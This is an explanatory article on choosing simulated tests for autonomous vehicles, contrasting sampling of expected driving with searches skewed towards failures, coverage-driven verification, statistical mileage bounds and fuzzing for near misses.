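# Testing autonomous vehicles in simulation: expected driving versus a search for failures

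## What are the two ways of choosing simulated tests?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for all or part of a journey. Developers test that software on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, which are programs that compute a road, its traffic and the vehicle's movements. Road driving alone is a slow way to demonstrate safety because serious crashes are rare. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) puts the distance needed for a statistical demonstration at millions or billions of miles.

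A simulator can produce whatever traffic its operators specify, so they have to choose which situations to test. They can draw the test drives in the proportions expected on the road, which helps estimate how often the vehicle will fail but produces mostly uneventful driving and only a little danger. Or they can favour situations that seem likely to make the vehicle fail, which helps show how it can fail.

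The contrast, in roughly these words, comes from Yoav Hollander of Foretellix, which sells tools for generating and evaluating driving scenarios. He has a commercial interest in persuading developers to search for failures, and his claims need checking against independent work.

### What one simulated test consists of

In a motorway cut-in, a car from the next lane moves into the space in front of the vehicle under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle. Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021), in *The ConScenD Dataset*, turned real manoeuvres of this kind into simulated ones. Each test uses three files. The first describes the road, and the second describes where each road user starts, how fast it travels and what event triggers its next action. The third holds the scenery. The simulator loads these files and moves the traffic forward in small time steps, while the driving software controls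 the ego vehicle and reacts to its simulated surroundings.

Simulated tests vary in how much of the real vehicle they include. Many run only the software, while others include the computer that will sit in the car. The sensors are also optional. In the second part of Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017), Hollander describes a radar simulator that could either imitate the raw radar signal or bypass the sensor and give the software a list of nearby objects. Bypassing the sensor is fine for studying how the vehicle reacts when another car cuts in, but it can't show whether the radar would have detected that car.

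The parameters are the quantities that differ from one run to the next. Tenbrock and colleagues use nine for the cut-in, including both cars' speeds, the side the other car comes from and its position within its lane. Three are enough here: the gap between the cars, the difference in their speeds, and the duration of the manoeuvre.

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic. Engineers call it logical if its parameters have only ranges, and concrete once every parameter has a value. Only a concrete scenario can run, and a logical scenario can yield any number of them, so tests have to be selected. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, make that selection explicit. In their language, SCENIC, the user writes a scenario as a probability distribution, and the computer draws concrete tests from it.

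The last part is the checker, code that monitors the run and determines whether the vehicle failed. The simplest checker reports a collision. *Test Specifications for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (Hungar, Köster and Mazzega, 2017) proposes a finer one that sets a maximum level of criticality for each scenario, so that a bad enough near miss also counts as a failure.

Some faults can't be found by judging each run on its own. In Foretellix's *Checking probabilistic components* (2016), Hollander imagines a vehicle that drifts out of its lane ten times as often as usual when the terrain is hilly and the sun is ahead. One drift proves little, so finding the fault means comparing the drift rate in those conditions with the rate elsewhere. That takes many runs and some reason to make the comparison.

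### The same cut-in, drawn twice

The expected distribution is how often each driving situation should occur where the vehicle will operate. Software engineers call it the operational profile. For the cut-in, it includes how often real drivers leave a gap of 4 metres, how often they leave 40, and similar frequencies for the other parameters.

Those frequencies have to come from somewhere, usually from recordings. Tenbrock and colleagues used drone footage of six motorway sites around Cologne, more than 16 hours of it, with about 110,000 vehicles. They wanted tests for a lane-keeping system limited to 60 km/h, so they kept only the cut-ins in which the ego vehicle was doing at most 70. That left 136. In most of them the ego vehicle was a second or two behind the spot where the other car came in, and eight began with less than 5 metres between the cars. A tester who drew cut-ins in these proportions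 would get one under 5 metres about 6 times in 100. (With only eight cases behind it, that figure is rough.)

The parameters also have to be sampled jointly. Drivers who squeeze into a small gap may tend to go faster than the car behind, and sampling gap and speed separately will produce combinations that rarely occur in real driving. Hollander reports from the same symposium that the Dutch research institute TNO therefore extracts joint distributions from its recordings.

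Simulation that draws its cases from the expected distribution is often called Monte Carlo simulation, as in Foretellix's *Don’t stay in Monte Carlo (for AV verification)* (2019). Others use the term for any simulation that involves randomness, but here it has the narrower meaning.

A bug-finding distribution uses the same scenario with different weights. The ranges in this table come from a worked example in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018). The weights in the last column are made up for illustration.

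| Parameter | Range | Expected distribution | A bug-finding distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap when the cut-in starts | 1 to 10 m | Wide gaps more often than narrow ones | Half the tests under 5 m |
| Speed of the other car | From 2 m/s faster to 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle | Usually faster | Usually slower |
| Time from touching the lane marking to being halfway across | 0.5 to 4 s | As drivers take it in recordings | Mostly under 1 s |

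Skewed tests can also cover situations missing from the recordings. When Tenbrock and colleagues looked at cars braking in front of the ego vehicle, the hardest deceleration they found at these low speeds was 3.3 m/s². The United Nations regulation for such lane-keeping systems specifies a test at 6 m/s², which replaying the low-speed recordings would never produce.

Both distributions have an outer limit in the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle's makers intend it to drive itself. Hungar's example is a "highway pilot" for passenger cars. It drives at up to 130 km/h in ordinary weather, changes lanes, overtakes and copes with stop-and-go traffic. Heavy rain, snow, fog and very slippery roads are outside its domain, and so are entering and leaving the motorway. A cut-in during a snowstorm would be an odd test of how well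 the highway pilot follows traffic, however many failures it produced. (Whether the system notices the snow and hands control back to the driver is a perfectly good test, but of something else.)

### Failures, bugs and the chance of hitting them

Suppose the software brakes too late whenever a car cuts in less than 5 metres ahead, because it waits too long before treating that car as the one to follow. Each run that ends in a collision is a failure. This excessive wait is the bug, the underlying cause that a fix removes. The bug's failure region is the set of all concrete scenarios in which it makes the vehicle fail, here every cut-in under 5 metres.

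The failure rate, q, is the probability that a scenario drawn from the expected distribution falls inside the failure region. The detection rate, d, is the same probability for a test drawn from the bug-finding distribution. If driving consisted only of the 136 recorded cut-ins, q would be 8/136, or about 0.06, and a tester drawing from the expected distribution would need 17 tests on average to find the first failure. With the invented weights in the table, d is 0.5 and the average is two tests. In a real domain, cut-ins are one of very many kinds of event, so q would be far smaller and a tester drawing from the expected distribution would need far more tests.

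Skewed testing does better in that example because the tester guessed right about where the software fails. If the software instead fails at wide gaps, perhaps because it judges that a car 9 metres ahead is still in the next lane, a tester who spends half the budget on gaps under 5 metres may meet the failure less often than ordinary driving would, in which case d is below q. The failure rate depends on the vehicle and the traffic, and the detection rate also depends on the tester's guesses. Zhao and colleagues, academics independent of Foretellix, take these quantities from an older debate in software engineering about which kind of testing leaves a program more reliable. They too associate scenario-based testing with finding defects and road mileage with judging whether a vehicle is fit for release, though they allow exceptions both ways.

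### The question in Stuttgart

In June 2017 Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) spoke at a symposium on autonomous vehicle testing in Stuttgart. His talk came out of PEGASUS, a German research project on criteria and methods for officially approving highly automated vehicles. Hollander was in the audience. His background was in checking computer chips, where engineers generate huge numbers of random tests, steer them towards unusual cases and measure coverage, meaning which planned situations and combinations the tests have exercised. He had written in Foretellix's *My impressions from the Stuttgart Autonomous Vehicles Test & Development symposium* (2015) that he aimed to extend that method beyond hardware.

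The first part of Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017) gives Hollander's account of a talk in which Hungar used the cut-in as an example. Hungar proposed simulating it many times, with random gaps and speeds drawn from their expected distributions, to compute a total risk profile. Hollander could not see why, and told Hungar that somebody looking for bugs would surely want a distribution that emphasised corner cases. In Hollander's paraphrase, Hungar replied that the talk concerned the needs of regulators. Regulators examine "expected bugs", whose probability and severity they can put into a risk formula, and they assume that manufacturers will deal with the "unexpected" ones.

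This is Hollander's account of the conversation, though he thanks Hungar for commenting on a draft. Hungar's slides from July 2018 fit it well. They start from the usual functional safety formula, which multiplies each hazard's exposure (how often the situation arises), controllability (how likely it is to end in an accident) and severity (how bad the accident would be). In one example, a car that a truck had hidden from view cuts in, and the product is 0.02 × 0.12 × 1.3, or about 0.003. The risk of the whole system is the sum of these products over all hazards.

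Hungar sketches the risk of an ordinary cut-in as a surface over gap and speed difference. The sketch contains no measurements, but it shows why he is interested in frequencies. The narrowest gaps are the most dangerous, but drivers seldom leave them, so the risk peaks at a gap of about 9 metres with the other car about 4 m/s slower. To find that peak, a regulator would need to know how often each kind of cut-in happens as well as which ones cause crashes.

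The slides also make Hollander's contrast slightly less sharp. Hungar approximates the total by dividing the surface into columns, with one test run for each, and he spaces the runs farther apart where an accident is unlikely, so his tests are already skewed towards danger. He weights the results by expected frequency when he adds them up, so estimating risk does not require spending most of the simulation time on uneventful driving.

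He acknowledges that the sum requires a reliable simulator, a complete specification of the tests, and knowledge of each scenario's frequency, accident probability and severity. His notes on these requirements include "few valid data available" and "only rough models available".

### Expected and unexpected bugs

Hollander explains his two kinds of bug with a vehicle that does not stop in time for a cyclist. The camera may have been too weak, the software may have combined its sensor data too slowly, and the brakes may not have been quite good enough. Everybody knew that these problems could occur, and was surprised only that they added up to a collision in some conditions. This is an expected bug, and a better camera may fix it.

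In Hollander's other version, the vehicle fails because the cyclist appears within a few seconds of the switch from manual to automatic driving, or while an urgent message is arriving from another vehicle. It could also fail because the cyclist appears on a bridge and nobody had trained the software on scenes with traffic passing underneath. Hollander counts these as unexpected bugs, along with situations that the designers never considered, such as an approaching tsunami.

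The word "expected" has two meanings here. An "expected distribution" describes how often situations occur, while an "expected bug" is one that someone already suspects. A camera's failure in fog that occurs once a year is an expected bug, but simulating expected driving will hardly ever reveal it. The bug after the switch to automatic driving is unexpected, yet drivers make that switch all the time, so a faithful simulation of whole journeys might reveal it quite soon.

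Changing the weights also doesn't help with a parameter that nobody listed. The highway pilot might, for example, mishandle any cut-in during its first three seconds in control. Tenbrock and colleagues start every simulated cut-in five seconds into the run, which is sensible because the software needs time to initialise. No choice of gaps and speeds, expected or skewed, would expose the bug with that setting. Testers would have to think of varying the start time, or vary many things without a particular reason. Hollander wants to bring the second practice over from chip testing.

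Hollander concedes that the line between his categories is not always clear. Unexpected bugs sometimes cluster in one small area, as expected ones do. Tests meant for expected bugs may also find unexpected ones, though he thinks they do so inefficiently, and the techniques for finding the two overlap considerably. A reader of his report objected that an unexpected bug becomes an expected one once somebody finds it and adds it to a common database. Hollander answered that by expected bugs he meant categories of trouble that designers can never remove completely, most obviously in machine vision, and that a particular software mistake is still unexpected even when its general type is familiar. His answer preserves the distinction for clear cases, but the bridge example still falls somewhere in between, because gaps in training data are now a very familiar type of trouble and a regulator could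 reasonably put them on the list.

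## What does simulating expected driving miss?

A test drawn from the expected distribution misses a failure region with probability 1 − q, where q is the failure rate. If the tests are independent, the probability that all T tests miss it is (1 − q)^T.

A tester who runs one million tests has roughly a 10% chance of finding a bug with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, because the probability that every test misses it is 0.9999999^1,000,000, or about 0.905. If the fleet then meets 100 million scenarios a year, the bug will cause about ten failures a year. The tester would have needed about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it before deployment.

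The same budget and fleet give these figures for other failure rates:

| Failure rate | Chance that a million tests find the bug | Fleet failures a year if the bug stays | Average failures a year, allowing for the chance that testers find and fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 1 | 1 |

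After a million tests, the most troublesome bugs are those with a failure rate near one in a million. The fleet encounters them often, yet the tests miss them more than a third of the time. With ten times as many tests, the most troublesome bugs would be those with a failure rate near one in ten million, and they would cause a tenth as many failures. Random testing does reduce risk, but a company that wants to cut the worst case from 37 failures a year to 0.37 has to run 100 times as many tests.

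### What failure-free driving proves

The same formula bounds the failure rate of a vehicle that hasn't failed yet. If F is the probability of a failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n, which shrinks as F grows. After n miles without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the F at which this chance equals 5%, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. Solving (1 − F)^n = 0.05 for the distance gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), which is almost exactly 3/F for small F.

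*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the test would also require that nobody died. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) used New York taxis as its benchmark. The taxis had one fatal or serious crash every 134 million miles, so the required distance was about 401 million miles.

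The task is manageable for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries or reported crashes. The calendar time also depends on the size of the fleet. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and calls the RAND figure of 400 years for 100 cars "just silly". His calculation is right, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether developers could prove safety before selling the cars, and a company with 100,000 of them on the road would already be selling them.

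Simulated miles cost much less than road miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is about 36 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the formula requires every mile to come from the expected distribution and from one unchanged version of the software. The simulation also has to include whatever causes deaths on real roads.

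### What a software update does to the evidence

Developers test in order to change the software, and the failure-free miles were driven by the version before the change. Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list exchange, writes that every update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates previous experience, and so does every change in the vehicle's surroundings. On a strict reading, the count of failure-free miles goes back to zero each time. A simulator helps because testers can run another million tests on the new version overnight. They have to draw new tests, though, because a team that has spent months fixing the failures in one set will pass that set whatever the software's failure rate on other tests.

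Going back to zero also discards what the engineers know. They may have good reasons to trust the vehicle before its first mile, such as a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that they have checked by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and revises it as the miles accumulate. But nobody has grounds for a complete prior, and with few or no failures on record, the result depends heavily on the parts the assessor made up.

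Zhao, Salako and colleagues deal with this by conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the vehicle's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Of the many priors consistent with that belief, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If there have been no deaths, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at one-hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The prior odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers are then 9 to 1. 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test driving only has to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

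An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts from odds of 1 to 9. Improving those odds by the required factor of 171 takes 476 million miles, so the conservative method can require more driving than the classical one. Under the conservative method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the vehicle is better than its engineering goal. Most of the reduction in required driving comes from the prior confidence, and if the argument for that confidence is weak, driving the 69 million miles proves little.

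Under this method, the number of miles an updated version must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain it is no worse, about 19 million at 99% confidence, and about 170 million at 80%. The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only 80% confidence that the new one is no worse.

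### Hollander's case for the rare 5%

In a 2019 post for Foretellix, Hollander recommends testing brand-new software mostly in the situations where the vehicle will spend 95% of its time, until it can turn, merge and obey traffic lights. After that, he thinks most of the simulation should go to the remaining 5%, which is large, varied and barely tested, and which a big fleet will encounter regularly. His examples include a woman walking a bicycle across a dark multi-lane road, and the minutes after an accident. He would add such dangers one or a few at a time, keeping everything else typical, at a rate that lets the engineers understand and debug the failures.

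Hollander offers no measurements, and the percentages are illustrative. For the rare 5% to cause most of the fleet's failures, as his argument requires, a scenario from it must be more than 19 times as likely to produce a failure as an ordinary one (0.95 divided by 0.05). That seems likely after developers have debugged ordinary driving but may well be false before then, which is why his concession matters. Which million tests to run next also depends on how bad the failures are. Scrapes in car parks could outnumber deaths on dark roads without mattering more.

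Difficult driving is rare in Waymo's logs. For *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of hard driving situations, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) automatically filtered 6,391,012 miles for eleven kinds of scenario, including construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road. The filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of the results, leaving 0.03% of the driving. A million random tests drawn in those proportions would contain about 300 difficult ones.

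Waymo considers these situations hard, but the vehicle did not necessarily fail in any of them. The filter also finds only what its rules describe. Still, the share is well over a hundred times smaller than Hollander's 5%, which makes random testing look even more wasteful. But for such a small share to cause most of the failures, its scenarios would have to be about 3,300 times as failure-prone as the rest.

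### A heavy tail of surprises

Hollander's advice also assumes that testing the rare situations will find all the bugs in them, which Koopman doubts. In his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each turning up once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. Both vehicles then drive a billion test miles, and the engineers fix every problem that appears.

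In a billion miles of driving, the first vehicle meets each of its surprises about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second meets only about 1% of its surprises, and fixing those thousand or so problems raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

A distribution has a heavy tail here when it contains so many rare events that together they make up a large part of the risk. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that, with such a tail, simply driving a vehicle and fixing each failure that occurs might never make it acceptably safe. The numbers in his example are hypothetical, and the slide that applies the idea to the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

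The pessimistic case holds only if the surprises are very numerous, similarly rare and separate, so that repairing one leaves the others in place. If 100,000 surprises came from 50 underlying mistakes, they would form 50 failure regions, and the vehicle would be much closer to Koopman's first example. Hollander's argument depends on something like this being true. Skewed tests might reach each surprise a thousand times as often as ordinary driving does, but if the surprises were separate, someone would still have to make 100,000 repairs.

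In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman gives reasons to expect many surprises. Many are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. For example, a car should stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed pole, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, but if a road worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman adds that retraining on a newly found case sometimes fails to fix it. He thinks developers can't catch every such case, and that the practical goal is to catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He considers that "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

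Random testing has one advantage here, because its results contain evidence about the tail. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. After a billion miles, Koopman's first vehicle will have almost no surprises that occurred only once, while the second will have about 990. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is the correct rate for the repaired vehicle. A developer could use these records to tell which of the two vehicles it had.

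In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Their upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure stays valid no matter how often the tester checks it. They let a developer count a failure as new if existing remedies would not fix it, which is close to what a separate failure region means here. They also note that no useful bound exists without data, because a heavy enough tail can keep the chance of a new failure close to 1. Their experiments used synthetic data and records of AI systems that write computer code, so they are not evidence about cars. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the same kind of estimate to conditions that a system has met, but too rarely to perform reliably in them.

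The basic count works only if the developer draws tests in the proportions expected in driving. A developer who runs only skewed tests will probably find more bugs, but can no longer use a simple count of new bugs to estimate how often the fleet would encounter the remaining ones.

### Rare behaviour in the data behind the simulator

Rarity also affects simulated traffic, because the recordings it is based on are mostly uneventful. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds simulations from dashcam videos, notes that within a fixed operational design domain, each extra hour of fleet driving adds mainly common scenarios, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, observe that the available data often contain only typical behaviour.

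Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, treat this as a general problem of machine learning. Engineers already knew the "curse of dimensionality", under which the number of combinations grows explosively with the number of parameters. The curse of rarity is that almost all the data contain almost no information about the events that matter. Training adjusts a program in small steps, each computed from an average over many examples. The 2022 preprint of the paper proves that if only a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical, and the rest contribute nothing but noise, the variance of that average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be without the noise. For ρ = 1 in a million, a value they give as an example, that means a million times. (The proof assumes that the critical and ordinary examples are equally noisy, which they consider reasonable early in training.)

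Liu and Feng apply the same reasoning to models of other road users. A model can fit the recordings closely and still easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of a one-in-a-million dangerous manoeuvre. A tester who runs a million scenarios with such a model may think that the scenarios come from the expected distribution, even though the dangerous manoeuvres occur at the wrong rate.

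*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models calibrated on real driving often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent extreme behaviour badly. As deviations from normal driving get larger, their probability falls much more slowly under a power law than under a bell curve, which makes large deviations almost impossible. The paper finds that a power law fits both human drivers and automated vehicles better.

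The power law describes how far drivers depart from normal behaviour, while Koopman's tail is made up of separate kinds of surprise. Even if very hard braking is more common than a bell curve implies, one repair may deal with all of it. The result is therefore a reason to correct the simulated drivers, but it does not show whether bugs will run out.

### Situations the simulator cannot produce

All the calculations so far concern situations that the simulator can produce but rarely does. Running more tests will eventually find bugs in these situations, and sampling from a bug-finding distribution will find them sooner if it makes the situations more likely. This includes situations with values missing from the recordings, such as the hard braking in the United Nations test.

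Other situations lie outside the model because it has no parameter for them or cannot combine its existing parameters to produce them. Their probability in simulation is zero, so the chance of missing them, (1 − 0)^T, is 1 for every T. The detection rate d is also zero, as it was for the bug in the highway pilot's first three seconds of control. As Koopman wrote in his 2018 slides, simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

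His 2026 article mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. In a simulator where clothing colour is a parameter and yellow is uncommon, a tester can dress half the pedestrians in yellow and find the bug within a few runs. If the simulator's designers gave every pedestrian the same grey coat, a billion crossings will not expose the bug, even if the tester favours dangerous speeds and distances. Counting the surprises seen only once doesn't help either, because the count may fall to zero when the tester has seen everything the simulator can produce, which is less than what happens in the real world.

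Generating scenarios with machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, warns that steering such a model towards dangerous scenarios may repeatedly produce the same narrow set of difficult cases. Other situations may then stay untested, even if the model could produce them.

The remedy is to enlarge the model, which requires ideas or observations from outside it. Koopman and Wagner recommend feeding the software inputs that no ordinary traffic model would generate, such as corrupted sensor data, infinite values or a clock that runs backwards. They report that this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed, though they give no counts. Road testing needs no list of parameters, because clothes, weather and much else vary on real roads whether or not anyone thought of them. But a test fleet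 that covers a million miles has about a 1% chance of meeting a situation that arises once every 100 million miles on average.

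## How are tests skewed towards failures?

Testers do not know in advance where the software fails, so they have to guide the search with other knowledge, such as a list of situations they distrust or a measure of how close a run came to a crash. That knowledge largely determines which failures the tests reach quickly and which they still miss.

### Coverage-driven verification

According to *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix* (Sinai, 2020), Hollander founded Verisity in 1995, before he turned to vehicles. The company sold software for testing chip designs, and he stayed until Cadence bought it ten years later. He still uses a chip as an example when he explains his method.

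Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016) uses the example of a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two 32-bit numbers. The circuit has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and the tester has time for a million runs. Drawing both numbers evenly from their whole range wastes most of those runs. Each number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the chance that the first number is zero in at least one of the million runs is about 1 in 4,300. Hollander thinks that drawing numbers as often as they occur in actual use is also a bad way to find bugs.

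Hollander would list the inputs at which the circuit might behave differently, such as zero, the largest number and small negative numbers, and give each a share of the runs. Suppose the tester also learns that the circuit looks up the product in a table when both numbers are below 64, and calculates it slowly otherwise. Then 63, 64 and 65 go on the list too, because designers often get such limits wrong by one. All other inputs still get some of the runs. If two areas look especially suspicious, Hollander might give each 30% of the runs and leave 40% for the rest.

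Engineers call the full procedure coverage-driven verification. For the motorway cut-in, it begins with a plan of what the tests have to cover. The engineers divide each parameter into ranges, called buckets. The gap, for example, might have buckets of 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 10 metres. If they suspect that two parameters interact, they ask for every combination of their buckets. Four buckets each for the gap, the speed difference and the duration make 64 combinations, which is manageable. Ten parameters with four buckets each would make about a million, so the engineers have to limit the plan to the combinations that worry them.

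A program then generates concrete scenarios at random, within constraints that rule out nonsense such as two cars starting in the same place. The draws are pseudorandom, meaning the same starting number always produces the same sequence. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), which applies the method to robots, points out that this makes tests repeatable. An engineer can therefore rerun a failure exactly while looking for its cause.

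After each run, the checker reports whether the vehicle failed, and a separate record shows which buckets the run filled. One test in a bucket is not enough. If the vehicle fails in 5% of a bucket's scenarios, the tester needs 59 tests, each with fresh values from within the bucket, for a 95% chance of finding the bug.

The last step is to steer the generator towards the gaps. According to the training company Doulos, the classical approach is to start with random tests and gradually tighten the constraints until the tests meet the coverage goals. Engineers can also write new scenarios for the empty buckets. When they find a bug, they may realise that the plan lacked a bucket. Adding it lowers the coverage figure until new tests fill the bucket.

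Some situations are hard to produce in a test because they depend on what the vehicle does. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation of a car travelling along a 99-metre road at about 20 mph. The researchers wanted pedestrians to step out between 12 and 21 metres ahead of the car, close enough to require a reaction but far enough for it to stop. Pedestrians who crossed at random moments often missed that window, so the researchers programmed them to wait on the pavement until the car was within about 22 metres. This produced twice as many useful tests as random generation. However, the simulated car never braked or steered, so the experiment measured only how often the situation arose.

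Software can choose some of the tests. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022) describes a program that generates many chip tests, predicts from earlier results which of them will fill gaps in coverage, and simulates only those. This makes sense when generating a test takes much less computing than running it, as is usually the case for driving. Hollander warned in 2016 that many people had tried to automate filling coverage gaps, but few of their tools were widely used. Such a program may also find a single way to raise the coverage figure and keep repeating it.

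### What a coverage plan leaves out

Intel used coverage on Banias, a processor for laptops, and published an unusually frank account of the results. Gluska, in *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias* (2003), explains that the engineers began with random tests, some of them aimed at particular functions. They turned to coverage about halfway through, when the number of new bugs started to fall. The design had been too unstable before then. This is close to Hollander's advice to test a new vehicle in ordinary driving first. (Intel was also a customer of Hollander's, since it built much of its test environment with Verisity's software.)

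The team monitored 1.3 million conditions and spent about 12% of its testing effort on coverage. Gaps in coverage led the team directly to 19 of the 360 design bugs that Intel found in the last six months before it sent the design for manufacture. Gluska had expected more, but he thinks the team would otherwise have missed at least ten of the 19.

Of those 19 bugs, 17 were in one unit, the most complicated and furthest behind schedule. The engineers had limited its coverage plan to the risky features because they were short of time. Gluska concludes that the plans for many other parts of the chip were too detailed and drew attention away from the risks. His evidence supports listing a few serious risks rather than everything that can vary, although a complicated new unit would probably have had more bugs under any plan.

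Another 160 of the 360 bugs, or 44%, were in functions that the coverage plan did not include. A further 37 were in functions it included, but in cases the planners had overlooked. The engineers found these bugs by other means. Many of the 160 were in features such as power saving, which the team had deliberately left until late, so not all of the omissions were oversights.

Here, an engineer's list of buckets skews the tests. The random values within each bucket can reveal bugs that nobody predicted, but a bucket missing from the list gets no extra tests. Filling every bucket is also weak evidence of quality if the list is poor. Hollander points out that tests can execute every line of a program even if somebody forgot to write half of its functions.

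### Mixing dangers into ordinary driving

Far more can vary on a road than in an arithmetic circuit. In a 2019 post for Foretellix, Hollander suggests an order for working through the possibilities. The team first builds a library of dangerous things, such as a driver who runs a red light or a sensor that stops working. It then draws on this library for each simulated drive, adding only one or a few dangers at first and more in later drives.

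Skewing tests towards failures can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a crash. Suppose a sensor fails in one scenario out of 100,000, and the software then crashes the vehicle one time in 50. A tester who simulates expected driving will see that crash once in 5 million scenarios on average. If the tester makes the sensor fail in every run and changes nothing else, the crash will happen about once in 50 runs.

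Starting with single dangers also makes the results easier to understand. If a vehicle crashes in fog with a broken radar while another car cuts in, an engineer can't immediately tell which of the three mattered. If the vehicle has already handled each danger alone and every pair, the engineer knows to look at the combination of all three. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A library of 20 dangers has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before the tester varies speeds or distances.

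Hollander makes an exception to this gradual order for individual engineers, who may want to run complicated mixtures early to stress a new feature or a fix. For the team, a failure that requires three dangers at once has almost no chance of appearing while they are testing dangers one at a time. Because the procedure draws its dangers from a library, any danger missing from that library appears only as often as it does in ordinary driving.

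### Searching for near misses

A search can start without a list of suspected failures. It uses the result of each run to choose the next, moving towards situations in which the vehicle nearly crashes. Many such methods borrow from fuzzing, in which testers repeatedly alter a program's inputs until it misbehaves.

Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, applied it to version 3.5 of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their program searches over what the surrounding cars do:

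1. It creates a set of scenarios at random. Each contains a sequence of manoeuvres for every surrounding car, which can stay in its lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down towards a target between 0 and 41 m/s.
2. It runs each scenario in a simulator with Apollo driving the ego vehicle. One run takes 3.6 minutes on average.
3. It scores how close the run came to a crash.
4. It keeps mainly the scenarios with the most dangerous scores, changes some of their manoeuvres at random, and swaps cars between scenarios.
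5. It runs the altered scenarios and repeats the process until the time is up.

The score uses the safety potential, δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the farthest the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A positive δ means the vehicle has room to stop. The program calculates δ four times a second and uses the lowest value in the run. In one of the crashes it found, Apollo was travelling at 41 km/h and started to brake 7.3 metres behind a car that had stopped abruptly. It needed at least 8.75 metres, so it was about 1.5 metres short.

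A checker that reports only crashes would give the same result for a run with 20 metres to spare and a run with half a metre. The score distinguishes them, which is useful because small changes to the second run are more likely to produce a crash. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that overtakes Apollo and cuts in front of it. If a random change makes that car speed up after the cut-in, δ rises and the program will probably discard the new version. If the car slows down instead, δ falls and the program will probably keep the new version for the next round.

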